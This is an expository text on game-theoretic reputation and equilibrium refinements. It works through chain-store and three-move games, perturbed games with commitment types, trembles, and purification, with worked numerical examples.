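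In the chain-store game of Dilmé and Kolb, the news that arrives after each town can change play even though no single piece of it is conclusive. A normal incumbent with a reputation to protect fights as the tough type does, so a fight does not reveal its type and the entrants still have reason to follow the news. Over a long enough series, the news almost always reveals that a normal incumbent is normal. Even so, entrants stay out in the early towns of a long series if fighting costs the incumbent no more than a certain threshold. Above the threshold, the first entrant enters if she initially assigns a low enough probability to the incumbent being tough.

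### When both players know the type is absent

In the three-move game, player 2's choice depends only on whether player 1 will continue at the end. Once she has proof that he is normal, she has no doubt about what he will do. In a long game, the penalised type can still affect play even when both players know it is absent, provided its absence is not common knowledge. Kreps and colleagues show how this happens in the repeated prisoners' dilemma, where player 1 might be restricted to tit-for-tat.

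They describe what each player knows with a partition, which divides the possible states of the world into groups. A player knows which group the true state is in, but not which state in the group it is. In their first example, player 1 is the tit-for-tat type in state 1 and normal in states 2 and 3. The partitions are

- player 1: {1}, {2, 3}
- player 2: {1, 2}, {3}

State 3 is very likely the true state. In it, player 2 knows that player 1 is normal, but player 1 cannot tell state 3 from state 2, where player 2 would still think he might be the tit-for-tat type. He therefore plays tit-for-tat until near the end, hoping that she is deceived. She knows he is normal but acts as if she were deceived, because she benefits from the cooperation too.

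Even a very small chance that player 2 is really in doubt matters, because player 1 would make his type common knowledge and end the cooperation if he defected first. Many rounds of cooperation can be worth more than one round's gain from defecting, even when multiplied by a small probability. Gains don't accumulate this way in the three-move game, so proof that usually arrives is enough.

The second example has four states. Player 1 is the tit-for-tat type only in state 1, and state 4 is almost certainly the true one. The partitions are

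- player 1: {1}, {2, 3}, {4}
- player 2: {1, 2}, {3, 4}

In state 4, player 2 knows that player 1 is normal, and player 1 knows that she knows. He still imitates tit-for-tat, and she plays along because she cannot rule out state 3, in which he would be unsure whether she knew.

Two states are linked if one of the players cannot tell them apart. A fact is common knowledge only if it holds in the true state and in every state connected to it by a chain of such links. In the first example, player 1 cannot tell state 3 from state 2, and player 2 cannot tell state 2 from state 1, where player 1 is the tit-for-tat type. In the second, the chain runs from state 4 through 3 and 2 to 1. Kreps and colleagues extend the pattern to chains of any length, with player 1's partition running {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5} and so on, and player 2's running {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and so on. They state that cooperation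 until near the end of the game remains rational in all these cases, but do not write out the proofs.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, work through a similar case with numbers. A store faces two entrants in turn, and there are three equally likely states. In state a, the store automatically fights every entrant. In states b and c, it can choose. The partitions are

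- store: {a}, {b, c}
- first entrant: {a}, {b}, {c}
- second entrant: {a, b}, {c}

In each market, the store gets 1 if the entrant stays out. If the entrant comes in, the store gets 0 by sharing the market and −0.2 by fighting. The entrant gets 0.8 by staying out, 1 if the store shares and 0 if the store fights.

Suppose the state is c and the first entrant comes in. The store cannot tell b from c, so it must do the same in both. If it shares, the second entrant knows it is not a predator and enters too, so the store gets 0 in total. If it fights, it loses 0.2 now. In state c, the second entrant knows the state and enters anyway. In state b, she still thinks that a and b are equally likely, so she expects 0.5 from entering and stays out for 0.8. Fighting therefore gives the store −0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.3 on average, which is better than sharing. The first entrant expects the store to fight, so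 she stays out.

In state c, the first entrant stays out even though it is common knowledge between her and the store that the store would rather share. This is also common knowledge between the two entrants, but not between the store and the second entrant, and the doubt between those two is enough to keep the first entrant out. The example explains the mechanism, but it does not show that a small doubt is enough, since the predatory state has probability one third.

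Rasmusen gives an example without repetition, in which the entrant is the uncertain player. The incumbent gets 0 from fighting a strong entrant, 300 from fighting a weak one and 50 from sharing. The types are equally likely, so an incumbent that cannot tell them apart fights. With probability 0.1, Nature tells the incumbent the entrant's type, but the entrant does not find out whether this has happened. A strong entrant gets −10 if the incumbent fights, 40 if it shares and 0 if she stays out. Her expected payoff from entering is 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 40 = −5, so she stays out, even when the incumbent has learned that she is strong and would have shared. She would enter if the probability that the incumbent is told were above 0.2, so, as in the three-move game, the doubt must be substantial to change behaviour in a single encounter.

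### Hidden moves without doubt about payoffs

In all these examples, someone is unsure about a player's payoffs or available choices, or about what another player knows of them. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, gets deterrence without this uncertainty. Everyone knows the payoffs, which are the same as Selten's, and only the order of moves changes. In each town, the store first decides whether it will fight or share if someone enters. The entrant, without seeing that decision, then decides whether to enter.

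The entrant's two decision points, one after each choice by the store, form one information set, so there is no longer a subgame that rules out the threat to fight. The equilibrium in which the store plans to fight and she stays out is now a sequential equilibrium. She correctly believes that the store has chosen to fight, and that choice doesn't lower the store's payoff because she never enters.

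Trockel admits that this is not very plausible in a single town, but thinks it is more plausible over 20 towns. Suppose the first seven rivals enter and the store fights them all. If this keeps out the next nine, the store earns 9 × 5 = 45, more than the 40 it would earn by sharing in every town. The eighth rival can therefore believe that a rational store would fight, and stay out without suspecting that the store enjoys fighting.

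Trockel argues that the reordered game is an equally correct model of Selten's story. In both versions, the entrant does not know how the store will react, and the store's choice matters only if she enters. The argument relies on the sure-thing principle, which holds that if one option is at least as good as another in every possible case, a person can choose it without knowing which case applies. But in a single town, by the same principle, the store should share. Sharing earns it 2 more if the entrant comes in and the same if she stays out, so even a tiny chance of entry makes choosing to fight a mistake. Trockel accepts that entry followed by sharing remains the only perfect equilibrium, the only one that survives when players occasionally make unintended choices.

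Trockel's model shows that imperfect information alone can make deterrence possible, but the original result, in which all 20 rivals enter and the store shares every time, is still a sequential equilibrium. Milgrom and Roberts's main model includes a small probability of a store that always fights and a small probability of one that always shares. In that model, deterrence is part of the only equilibrium in which all players are sequentially rational. Because of these types, entrants have reason to expect that a store that has fought will fight again, so the normal store has a reason to fight.

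Milgrom and Roberts wrote that reputations require players to have different information about one another's options or motives. Trockel disputes this, and objects that a theorist who chooses the uncertainty cleverly enough can obtain almost any result. Trockel sees multiple equilibria as an advantage, because people draw different conclusions from the same record of fights. Trockel also proposed an experiment in which people play both versions of the chain-store game. If they behaved differently in the two, this would be evidence against the sure-thing principle, and the claim that the two versions are equivalent depends on that principle.

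## In what sense is the perturbed game close to the original?

The three-move game still has an equilibrium in which the normal player 1 stops immediately when the penalised type has a probability of one in a million. This counts against backward induction only if the perturbed game is close to the original. Levine and colleagues give a condition for closeness, and find that which equilibria an analyst can reject depends on which kinds of uncertainty about payoffs she allows.

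### The convergence criterion

The condition applies to a sequence of perturbed games, numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, all built from the same tree. One version of the tree, the main version, stands for the original game. The sequence approaches the original if

- every player's payoff at every end of the main version converges to the payoff in the original game
- the probability that Nature selects the main version converges to 1
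- the size of the payoffs in all versions, and the number of versions, stay within bounds that do not depend on k.

Levine and colleagues offer this as a sufficient condition, not as a measure of distance between any two games. They think the bound on the number of versions is probably unnecessary, but a game with two moves shows that the bound on payoffs is essential.

Player 1 chooses L, which ends the game with a payoff of 2 for each player, or R, which gives player 2 the move. She then chooses U, which gives him 3 and her 1, or D, which gives both of them 0. By backward induction, she would choose U, so he chooses R.

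Suppose that with probability 1/k Nature selects a version in which R followed by U costs player 1 2k instead of earning him 3, and that he does not see Nature's choice. If he expects U, choosing R is worth

3(1 − 1/k) − 2k/k = 1 − 3/k,

which is below 2 for every k. He therefore chooses L however rare the bad version becomes, because the loss grows as fast as its probability shrinks. "L and U" is then an equilibrium of every game in the sequence, although in the original game a player 1 who expects U would choose R. If the loss stays at 2, choosing R is worth 3 − 5/k, and the bad version soon stops mattering.

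| k | Probability of the bad version | Value of R if the loss is 2k | Value of R if the loss is always 2 | Value of L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.7 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.97 | 2.95 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.997 | 2.995 | 2 |

The penalty that counts departures from a plan satisfies the bound, because a player cannot depart more often than he moves.

### Why only Nash equilibria can appear in the limit

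Once payoffs have a bound, a shrinking perturbation of a fixed game cannot create an outcome that no Nash equilibrium of that game produces. Suppose it could. Then, as k grows, behaviour in the main version would approach a set of strategies from which some player could gain an amount g in the original game by switching. Let him make the same switch in the perturbed game wherever he cannot rule out the main version. He gains about g if Nature has selected the main version. If it has selected another, he loses at most 2B, where B is the bound on the size of payoffs. With ε as the total probability of the other versions, his average gain is at least about

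(1 − ε)g − 2Bε.

This is positive once ε is below g/(g + 2B), so for large k he would want to switch, and the strategies were not an equilibrium of the perturbed game after all.

In the two-move game, for instance, "R and D" is not a Nash equilibrium, because player 1 could gain 2 by switching to L. If no payoff in any version exceeds 3 in absolute value, the threshold is 2/(2 + 6) = 1/4. So if the main version has exactly the original payoffs and the unlikely versions have a total probability below 1/4, there is no equilibrium in which the players play "R and D" in the main version.

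The same argument applies to the repeated prisoners' dilemma with a fixed number of rounds. Every Nash equilibrium of that game leads to defection in every round, so any cooperation by the normal types must disappear as ε goes to zero. Kreps and colleagues obtain cooperation over many rounds by holding ε fixed and lengthening the game.

### How a small doubt becomes a large one

The limit argument uses expected payoffs calculated before anyone has moved, and a type with probability ε and bounded payoffs contributes very little to them. Refinements such as subgame perfection also evaluate choices at points that players may never reach. That evaluation depends on the probability of each type given that play has reached the point in question.

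In the three-move game, player 2's belief that she faces the penalised type rises from ε to 1 if she expects the normal type never to make the move she has just seen.

Dekel and Fudenberg (1990), in *Rational Behavior with Payoff Uncertainty*, use Bayes' rule to show that such large revisions must be rare. Player 2's belief in the unlikely type has to average ε over everything she might observe, so the probability that it rises to x or more is at most ε/x. In the mixed equilibrium of the three-move game with ε = 0.1, her belief rises to 2/3 whenever she gets the move. The bound is then 0.1/(2/3) = 0.15, and she gets the move in exactly 15% of games. Two games can therefore be very close on average but differ greatly in what a surprised player should believe.

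### Near-strict equilibria

Levine and colleagues want to find out which equilibria an analyst could safely reject, so they use the most demanding standard they can think of. A Nash equilibrium is strict if every player would lose by changing strategy alone, ignoring changes that affect only points his own earlier moves have ruled out. A strict equilibrium passes all the standard refinements. An equilibrium of the original game is near strict if strict equilibria of games that approach the original converge to it. They require strategies, not just outcomes, to converge at every information set that includes a point of the main version, even off the equilibrium path.

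How many equilibria are near strict depends on which neighbouring games the analyst considers possible.

The equilibrium "L and D" of the two-move game shows how much it matters which small changes we allow. Player 1 chooses L because player 2 plans to choose D, and this plan doesn't affect player 2's payoff because she never moves. Suppose first that we write the game as a table of strategies and allow any small change to its payoffs. We can then add 0.01 to player 2's payoff for "L and D" without changing her payoff for "L and U". Player 2 would now lose by switching to U, so the equilibrium is near strict. Similar bonuses show that every pure-strategy Nash equilibrium of any table is near strict.

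But "L and U" and "L and D" lead to the same end of the tree. An analyst who trusts the tree can change the payoffs only at its ends, so any change affects both entries equally. After a small change, player 2 still does better with U if player 1 chooses R, and equally well with U or D if player 1 chooses L. Player 2 therefore never loses by switching from D to U, so "L and D" is not near strict when the players know the payoffs and only the analyst is slightly unsure of them. It can become near strict only if the players themselves are unsure of the payoffs.

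### Types that carry news about someone else's payoffs

Suppose Nature selects between the two versions in the following table, and only player 1 sees which one. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| How the game ends | Likely version (probability 1 − ε) | Unlikely version (probability ε) |
|---|---|---|
| L | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| R, then U | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| R, then D | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In one equilibrium, player 1 chooses L in the likely version and R in the unlikely one, and player 2 chooses D. She moves only in the unlikely version, where she gets 1 from D and 0 from U. Player 1 gets 2 from L and 0 from R in the likely version, and 1 from R and 0 from L in the unlikely version. Both players would lose by switching, whatever the value of ε, so the equilibrium is strict and "L and D" is near strict in the original game. With ε = 0.001, switching to U would lower player 2's expected payoff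 by only 0.001, but any positive loss is enough for a strict equilibrium.

The equilibrium survives because player 2's payoffs differ between the two versions of the game. If she got 1 from U and 0 from D in both, she would choose U whatever she believed about player 1, and the normal player 1 would choose R. Adding a rare player 2 who prefers D, with probability η, would not help, because R would then be worth 3(1 − η) to the normal player 1, which is more than 2 whenever η is below one third. "L and D" therefore survives only if player 1 may know something about player 2's payoffs that she does not know herself. This can happen in practice, as when a buyer reasonably takes a seller's eagerness to sell as bad news about the goods.

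Levine and colleagues prove that if the analyst admits doubts of this kind, every Nash equilibrium in pure strategies is near strict, in any game tree. Their proof gives each player one penalised type for every pure strategy, all equally likely. Each player is independently penalised with probability 1/k and learns only his own type. The normal players' payoffs depend on the equilibrium to be justified:

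- A normal player facing at least one penalised player loses 1 for each departure from his part of the equilibrium.
- If everyone is normal, each player has his original payoff, minus 1/k for each departure from his part of the equilibrium.

The sequence meets the convergence criterion, since the probability that everyone is normal approaches 1 and the charge of 1/k goes to 0. The penalised players follow their assigned strategies. The argument that normal players strictly prefer to follow the equilibrium relies on the fact that play reaches, with positive probability, every information set that a normal player's own moves do not rule out. This holds because, for every combination of strategies the other players might use, some penalised types use it.

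At an information set on the equilibrium path, if everyone is normal, following the equilibrium is at least as good for a normal player as anything else, and the small charge breaks any tie. If someone is penalised, the normal player loses by departing. At an information set off the equilibrium path, a normal player knows that someone else must be penalised, since normal players would not have brought play there. Given his payoffs, he then does best by following the equilibrium.

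For "L and D" in the two-move game with k = 100, a penalised player 1 gives player 2 the move in 0.5% of games, and a normal player 2's payoffs then make D the best choice.

The result does not require these exact payoffs and probabilities, since the equilibrium stays strict under sufficiently small further changes. But the theorist chose the payoffs to justify D by making a normal player 2 prefer it when player 1 is penalised, and with other payoffs the same method would justify "R and U". Levine and colleagues conclude that an analyst can reject a pure Nash equilibrium only if she is certain that players will not infer anything about their own payoffs from one another's unexpected moves. They leave the reader to judge whether an analyst's doubts could be so broad.

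### Types that concern only their own payoffs

Models of reputation usually assume that each player's private information is only about his own payoffs and that the players' types are independent. These assumptions exclude "L and D" but still allow the stopping equilibrium of the three-move game. Both players always receive the same payoff in that game, so each cell of its table contains a single number.

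| Player 1's strategy | Player 2 stops | Player 2 continues |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 2 | 2 |
| Continue, then continue | 1 | 3 |
| Continue, then stop | 1 | 0 |

Levine and colleagues connect such cases to perfection in the normal form, the table of strategies. A tremble in this form is a slip from one whole strategy to another. They call a pure equilibrium strictly perfect if each player's strategy is strictly best against some small trembles by the others that give every strategy positive probability, and stays strictly best as those trembles shrink to zero.

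Suppose player 1 means to stop at once, but follows "continue, then stop" with probability 2% and "continue, then continue" with probability 0.5%. Player 2's plan matters only when he doesn't stop at once. Those cases add 0.025 × 1 = 0.025 to her average payoff if she plans to stop, and 0.005 × 3 = 0.015 if she plans to continue. Planning to stop is strictly better, and it stays better if both probabilities shrink in proportion. Player 1 gets 2 from stopping at once. If player 2 continues by mistake 1% of the time, he gets only 0.99 + 0.03 = 1.02 from continuing twice. The stopping equilibrium is therefore strictly perfect.

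A theorist can replace each tremble with a type. If player 1 plays "continue, then stop" by mistake 2% of the time, the perturbed game instead has a 2% chance of a penalised player 1 who follows that strategy on purpose. Player 2 faces the same mixture of behaviour as before, so the same plan is strictly best. Levine and colleagues use this replacement to prove that every strictly perfect equilibrium is near strict when types are independent. The method does not work for "L and D", because any chance of R, however small and whatever its cause, makes U better than D.

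The converse fails because the main version may have slightly different payoffs from the original. Suppose two players choose left or right at the same time, and both get 1 if both choose left and 0 otherwise. "Both right" is a Nash equilibrium, since neither can gain by switching alone, but it is not perfect, because left is better if there is any chance that the other player chooses left. Now let both get 1/k if both choose right, and let each choose left by mistake with probability 1/k². Choosing left then has an expected payoff of 1/k², and choosing right has an expected payoff of (1 − 1/k²)/k, which is larger for every k ≥ 2, so "both right" is near strict.

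Levine and colleagues include such cases by calling an equilibrium quasi-perfect if it is strictly perfect in some sequence of games that have the same tree as the original and payoffs converging to the original payoffs. With independent types, a pure equilibrium is near strict exactly when it is quasi-perfect. In the two-move game, no small bonus could make "L and D" quasi-perfect, because L leads to the same outcome whatever player 2 plans to do.

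### Types that are clues to other types

Two players may resemble each other even if neither knows anything about the other's payoffs that the other doesn't also know. Levine and colleagues suggest that such players might have gone to the same school or learned game theory from similar teachers. An odd move by one would be evidence that the other is odd too. In a two-player game, this resemblance adds no perfect equilibria because each player has only one opponent, but it can matter to a third player who is watching both.

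A game with the same structure as one of theirs shows the effect. Player 1 can end the game, which gives everyone 0, or pass the move to player 3. Player 3 can decline to bet, which gives her 0 and player 1 −1. If she bets, she chooses bet A or bet B at the same time as players 1 and 2 each choose heads or tails. Player 1 gets 2 if his choice matches player 2's and 0 otherwise, while player 2 wants the choices to differ. The table gives player 3's payoffs.

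| Choices of players 1 and 2 | Bet A | Bet B |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 1 | −2 |
| Both tails | −2 | 1 |
| One heads, one tails | 1 | 1 |

In equilibrium, players 1 and 2 each choose heads half the time, so each bet is worth (1 − 2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.25. Player 3 therefore bets, and player 1, who expects an average of 1, passes the move to her. Small doubts with independent types cannot change this, because as long as players 1 and 2 choose independently, one of the two bets is worth at least 0.25, whatever the probabilities of heads.

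But suppose there is a small probability that players 1 and 2 are both committed to heads, and an equal probability that both are committed to tails, and that a committed player 1 always passes. If the normal player 1 ends the game at once, player 3 can infer from a pass that the two choices will match, with heads and tails equally likely. Either bet is then worth (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5 to her, so she declines. The normal player 1 would therefore get −1 by passing and gets 0 by ending the game, so ending it is optimal. No player has private information about player 3's payoffs. She declines only because she thinks the types of players 1 and 2 are correlated.

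For types of this kind, Levine and colleagues weaken perfection to allow correlated trembles, in which different players' mistakes may tend to occur together. An equilibrium is near strict if every player's strategy is strictly best against some such trembles as they shrink. If small payoff changes are also allowed, this condition again characterises near strict equilibria exactly. Levine and colleagues also suggest another interpretation, in which the players may see a common signal that the analyst left out of the model. The analyst might think this very unlikely beforehand, but an unexpected move could make it seem probable.

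### Rational play without equilibrium

Dekel and Fudenberg assume that players are rational and expect one another to be rational, but not that they correctly anticipate one another's strategies, as they would in equilibrium. They show that when players have small doubts about one another's payoffs, this assumption justifies only one round of deleting weakly dominated strategies, followed by repeated deletion of strictly dominated ones. A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy is better whatever the other players do, and weakly dominated if some other strategy is never worse and sometimes better. Many theorists would instead keep deleting weakly dominated strategies from each smaller game that results.

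In the three-move game, "continue, then stop" gives player 1 at most 1, compared with 2 from stopping at once, so it is deleted in the first round. Player 2 then never does worse by continuing than by stopping, and does better if player 1 continues twice. A second round of weak deletion would remove her plan to stop, and player 1 would then continue. But she might believe that a normal player 1 will stop at once, and that with a small probability ε he is an odd type who will continue and then stop. Planning to stop then earns her ε more than planning to continue, so her plan to stop survives, and so does player 1's plan to stop at once.

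A strict advantage is more robust to small perturbations. In the two-move game, the first round removes D because U is never worse. R then beats L by 3 to 2, and a small chance that player 2 is an odd type who chooses D does not reverse this, so only "R and U" remains. A normal player can always carry out the first round because she knows her own payoffs, but later rounds depend on what she thinks the others have ruled out.

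If others may know more about a player's payoffs than she does, even the first round fails, and only repeated deletion of strictly dominated strategies remains. In the two-move game this removes nothing, so "L and D" is possible again. The broader the doubts, the less a surprised player has to assume about the others. Wang notes that when every strategy could be rational under some possible payoffs, beliefs off the equilibrium path are essentially unrestricted. An analyst who allows fewer doubts can keep some stronger predictions, including those that require a surprised player to keep believing the others are rational for as long as their moves allow it.

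Dekel and Fudenberg's result holds whether or not the players agree on the probabilities of the types. This makes it easier to apply, because agreement is hard to justify when Nature's move is only a modelling device. Dekel and Gul (1997), in *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory*, point out that there was then no earlier stage at which the players could have held common beliefs about the move.

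Other assumptions lead to the same deletion procedure. Borgers (1994), in *Weak Dominance and Approximate Common Knowledge*, assumes that players maximise expected payoff and give every strategy of the others positive probability, and that this is approximately common knowledge. *The equivalence of the Dekel-Fudenberg iterative procedure and weakly perfect rationalizability* (2000) reaches it by perturbing strategies instead of payoffs.

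The procedure permits cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma, which Nash equilibrium rules out. The procedure's first step deletes strategies that cooperate in the last round of play, but strict dominance cannot then remove cooperation in the round before it. Dekel and Fudenberg use a three-round game to show how rational players might come to cooperate. With probability ε, player 1 is an odd type who cooperates in the first two rounds, and cooperates in the third only if player 2 cooperated in the second.

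Suppose player 2 expects a normal player 1 always to defect. If he cooperates in the first round, she concludes that he is the odd type. She then earns 1 + a by cooperating in the second round and defecting in the third, but only a by defecting in both, where a is the payoff from defecting against a cooperator. A normal player 1 who foresees this can cooperate in the first round, when she defects, and defect in the second, when she cooperates. He earns a + b in total, where b is the payoff from cooperating against a defector. If a + b is above 0, this is better than always defecting.

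Each player chooses rationally given their own expectations, but those expectations conflict. Player 2 cooperates because she thinks a normal player 1 would not imitate the odd type, and he imitates it because he expects her to think so. In a Nash equilibrium, she would know how often he imitates it, and for small ε the normal players almost always defect.

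## How does suspecting a different type differ from suspecting a mistake?

When a player makes an unexpected move, the others can treat it as a mistake or suspect that he is a different type than they thought. Both explanations fit the move, but a mistake doesn't help them predict what he will do next, whereas a type that follows a plan will keep following it.

### Independent slips

Selten introduced trembles, or slips, in 1975. In his version for game trees, slips at different information sets are independent. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 2* of an MIT course, describes this as treating one person at two information sets as two different players.

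Suppose each choice in the three-move game goes wrong 1% of the time. Player 1 intends to continue at his last move. If player 2 gets the move, she expects him to stop at his last move only 1% of the time, even if she did not expect him to continue at the start. Continuing is worth 0.99 × 3 = 2.97 to her, compared with 1 from stopping, so she intends to continue. Player 1 therefore intends to continue at the start, and as mistakes become rarer, the only outcome left is the one in which each player gets 3.

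As in the earlier analysis, player 2 stops only if she thinks player 1 will stop at his last move with probability at least 2/3. That probability stays near zero if she suspects independent slips, but it can rise to near 1 if she suspects a penalised type with the plan "continue, then stop", because the same plan produces both moves.

Suppose player 2 thinks the normal type intends to stop at once but continues by mistake with probability t, and that the penalised type has probability ε. When both probabilities are small, Bayes' rule implies that her belief in the penalised type is above 2/3 if that type is more than about twice as likely as a mistake. With ε = 0.001 and t = 0.0001, her belief is 91% and continuing is worth about 0.27 to her, so she stops. With the same ε and t = 0.01, her belief is 9% and continuing is worth about 2.7, so she continues. Making both probabilities a thousand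 times smaller would hardly change either result. Wolitzky notes that refinements such as sequential equilibrium implicitly assume that an early departure is most likely a random mistake.

### Dilmé's concept

Kreps and Wilson also described sequential equilibrium strategies as exactly the limits of Nash equilibria in a series of slightly altered games, where players sometimes slip at an information set and payoffs change a little. Dilmé keeps this description but applies the slips to mixed strategies, which are lotteries over complete plans. In his altered games, each player must follow every plan with at least some small probability, and gives a plan more than this minimum only if it is a best reply.

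A set of mixed strategies is a sequential equilibrium in mixed strategies if Nash equilibria of games with minimum probabilities on strategies approach it as those probabilities shrink to zero and the payoffs approach the original ones. Dilmé interprets the minimum probabilities as rare behavioural types, another name for commitment types. Before play begins, Nature decides independently for each player whether he is normal or follows a randomly drawn plan.

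For the three-move game, Dilmé uses the probabilities given earlier as minimums: 1/n for "continue, then stop" and 1/n² for every other plan of either player. In equilibrium, both players give the plans that continue only their minimum probabilities. A player 1 who has continued will therefore stop later with probability

(1/n) / (1/n + 1/n²) = n / (n + 1).

| n | Probability that player 2 gets the move | Chance that player 1 then stops at his last move | Player 2's payoff from continuing |
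|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44% | 75% | 0.75 |
| 10 | 11% | 91% | 0.27 |
| 100 | 1.01% | 99% | 0.03 |

Player 2 gets 1 from stopping, so she prefers to stop in every row. Player 1's best alternative to stopping at once is to continue twice. Because player 2 continues only with probability 1/n², this gives him an expected payoff of 1 + 2/n², which in every row is less than the 2 he gets by stopping at once. As n grows, play almost always ends at the first move, so stopping at once is the outcome of a sequential equilibrium in mixed strategies, without any change to the payoffs. The outcome in which both players get 3 is also the outcome of such an equilibrium.

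The concept still rules out some equilibria. If a Nash equilibrium does not qualify, no game with small enough changes of this kind has an equilibrium close to it. In the two-move game of the previous section, for example, "L and D" fails because any chance of R makes U better than D, even after a slight change in payoffs.

### Reny's weakly sequential equilibrium

Reny had reached the same predictions in 1992 without using types. Like sequential equilibrium, his weakly sequential equilibrium requires consistent beliefs, but it requires a player to choose optimally only at information sets that his own strategy does not rule out. At any other information set, the player has already departed from his strategy, and Reny thought it was hard to justify assuming that he would play rationally from then on.

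In the three-move game, suppose player 1's strategy is to stop at both his first and last moves, and player 2's strategy is to stop. This is not a sequential equilibrium, because player 1 would get 0 by stopping at his last move and 3 by continuing. But Reny's definition doesn't require him to choose well there, because his own first move prevents him from reaching that point. It does require player 2 to choose well, because she has not departed from her strategy. Her choice is optimal, since stopping gives her 1 and continuing would give her 0 if player 1 then stopped.

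Dilmé proves that the two concepts allow the same outcomes in every finite game with perfect recall. These include every sequential equilibrium outcome. If no player moves more than once on any path through the tree, they include no others, because then no player can reach a decision by departing from his own strategy.

In the three-move game, stopping at once survives only because player 1 moves twice, so player 2 has to predict the next move of the same player who surprised her. If a third player with the same payoffs made the last move, and the players' types were independent, player 2 would expect the third player to continue whatever she suspected about player 1. She would then continue, and so would player 1.

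Weakly sequential equilibrium can be easier to check than Dilmé's definition because it doesn't require solving a series of games, but finding an equilibrium can still be hard. Cao and Dang (2025), in *A Characterization of Reny's Weakly Sequentially Rational Equilibrium*, point out that Reny proved existence only indirectly, through normal-form perfect equilibria. They give a direct proof and a method of computation.

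### Slips from one whole plan to another

Normal-form perfection, in which players may slip from one whole plan to another, also goes back to Selten. It differs from Dilmé's concept only in requiring payoffs to stay exactly as they are. Dilmé shows that the two give the same equilibria for generic payoffs, meaning that the result can fail only in exceptional cases, such as exact ties, that almost any small change in payoffs would remove. According to Hillas and Kohlberg's *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, Reny, as well as Levine and colleagues, shows that any normal-form perfect equilibrium can be sustained once an unexpected move may be a sign of irrationality or of different payoffs.

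When payoffs tie exactly, independent slips can allow an outcome that types rule out. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, give an example in which player 1 can either choose a payoff of 1 or 0 for both players or let player 2 choose. Suppose player 1 would slip 2% of the time when choosing and player 2 only 1%. Player 1 then expects 0.99 from letting player 2 choose and 0.98 from choosing herself, so she lets player 2 choose. A normal player 1 who instead worries about types makes the choice herself, because she knows that she is normal but player 2 might be a type that chooses 0.

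Blume and Meier find it odd to ignore one's own future mistakes altogether. They propose an equilibrium in which players allow for their own mistakes but treat them as infinitely less likely than other players'. Dilmé notes that, in a similar game, small payoff changes remove the disagreement between the two kinds of perfection. For generic payoffs, every outcome that is perfect when players make mistakes separately at each information set is also perfect when they make mistakes in choosing a whole plan.

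### Payoff shocks instead of irrational types

Dilmé's third equivalence concerns purification, which Harsanyi proposed in 1973 to explain why players would randomise. Suppose each player's payoffs include a small shock that only he sees. He then almost always has a single best choice, but his behaviour looks random to the others. A Nash equilibrium is purifiable if equilibria of games with such shocks approach it as the shocks become negligible.

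If the shocks can change every entry in the table of strategies separately, every Nash equilibrium is purifiable. In a game tree, shocks change payoffs only at the ends, and Dilmé proves that the purifiable equilibria are then exactly the sequential equilibria in mixed strategies. His shocks are nearly always tiny, but occasionally they are large enough to make any given plan a player's best choice whatever the others do. These rare large shocks replace the behavioural types, because they ensure that for every move in the tree, someone has a reason to make it. The same equilibria survive whether players suspect one another of being irrational or know that everyone is rational and are only unsure about payoffs.

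Purifiability requires only that some suitable series of shocks exists, and Dilmé lets a player's shocks at different endings of the game depend on one another. So a theorist can assume that a player 1 with an unusual reason to continue at the start usually also has an unusual reason to stop at the end.

In *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, Bhaskar and Stinchcombe (2024) assume that payoff shocks are independent across the game's possible ends as well as across players. They study the centipede game, where two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or pass. By backward induction, the first player should end it at once. Even when the shocks are tiny, player 2 cannot conclude from an unexpected pass that player 1 is very likely to end the game at his next turn. But if each player's shocks are also identically distributed, only the backward-induction strategies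 are purifiable.

The same restriction removes the stopping equilibrium of the three-move game. Suppose player 2 almost always stops. If player 1 continues, the most likely reason is a shock that raises his payoff from her stopping or lowers his payoff from stopping at once. When shocks are independent and identically distributed, neither kind is evidence that he would stop at his last move. Player 2 still expects him to continue there, so she should continue too. Whether payoff uncertainty supports stopping therefore depends on how a player's shocks at different endings are correlated.

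### Should a deviator be presumed rational?

Reny argues that if both players are sure that a rational player 1 stops at once, then a player 1 who continues has already shown that he is not what they thought, and player 2 may take him to be, in Reny's word, "crazy". *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games* (Reny 1995) goes further and describes a game in which the players' common belief in one another's rationality cannot hold after every possible course of play. Reny argues that it can then be rational to depart from subgame perfection, even if everyone began with that belief.

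A defender of sequential equilibrium can reply that people make isolated mistakes, and that someone who has just made one still has every reason to choose well afterwards. Player 1 would gain 3 by continuing at his last move, however he got there. Milchtaich (2026), in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, develops a principle that supports this reply, which is that an unexpected position should be explained by no more departures than are needed to reach it. If player 1's strategy was to stop at the start and continue at the end, a single departure accounts for everything player 2 has seen, and she has no reason to expect another. Milchtaich calls the principle simple but crude. It counts each odd move separately, even though two odd moves would have a single cause if player 1 were a different type.

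Interpreting an unexpected move as a mistake also requires judgements about likelihood when a player cannot tell which mistake occurred. In one of Milchtaich's examples, player 1 is supposed to stay out but might enter by L or by R, and player 2 sees only that he has entered. Her planned reply is best if he played R but not if he played L, and sequential equilibrium lets the theorist assume she believes he played R. Milchtaich would accept a reply only if it were optimal under every belief that assumes no unnecessary departures from the planned strategies. Some games have no equilibrium that meets this standard.

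Hillas and Kohlberg defend backward induction differently. Before treating a move as proof of irrationality, they ask whether a rational player might make it. Suppose that player 1 continues and that both players remain confident of each other's rationality. Player 1 will continue at the end, so player 2 continues, and player 1 gets 3 instead of 2. A rational player 1 would therefore continue, so continuing cannot show that he is irrational, and the stopping equilibrium fails. By the same test, a rational first player ends the centipede game at once. Hillas and Kohlberg then see no need to require any particular behaviour after a pass, so their argument supports the outcome of backward induction but not every choice in the strategies.

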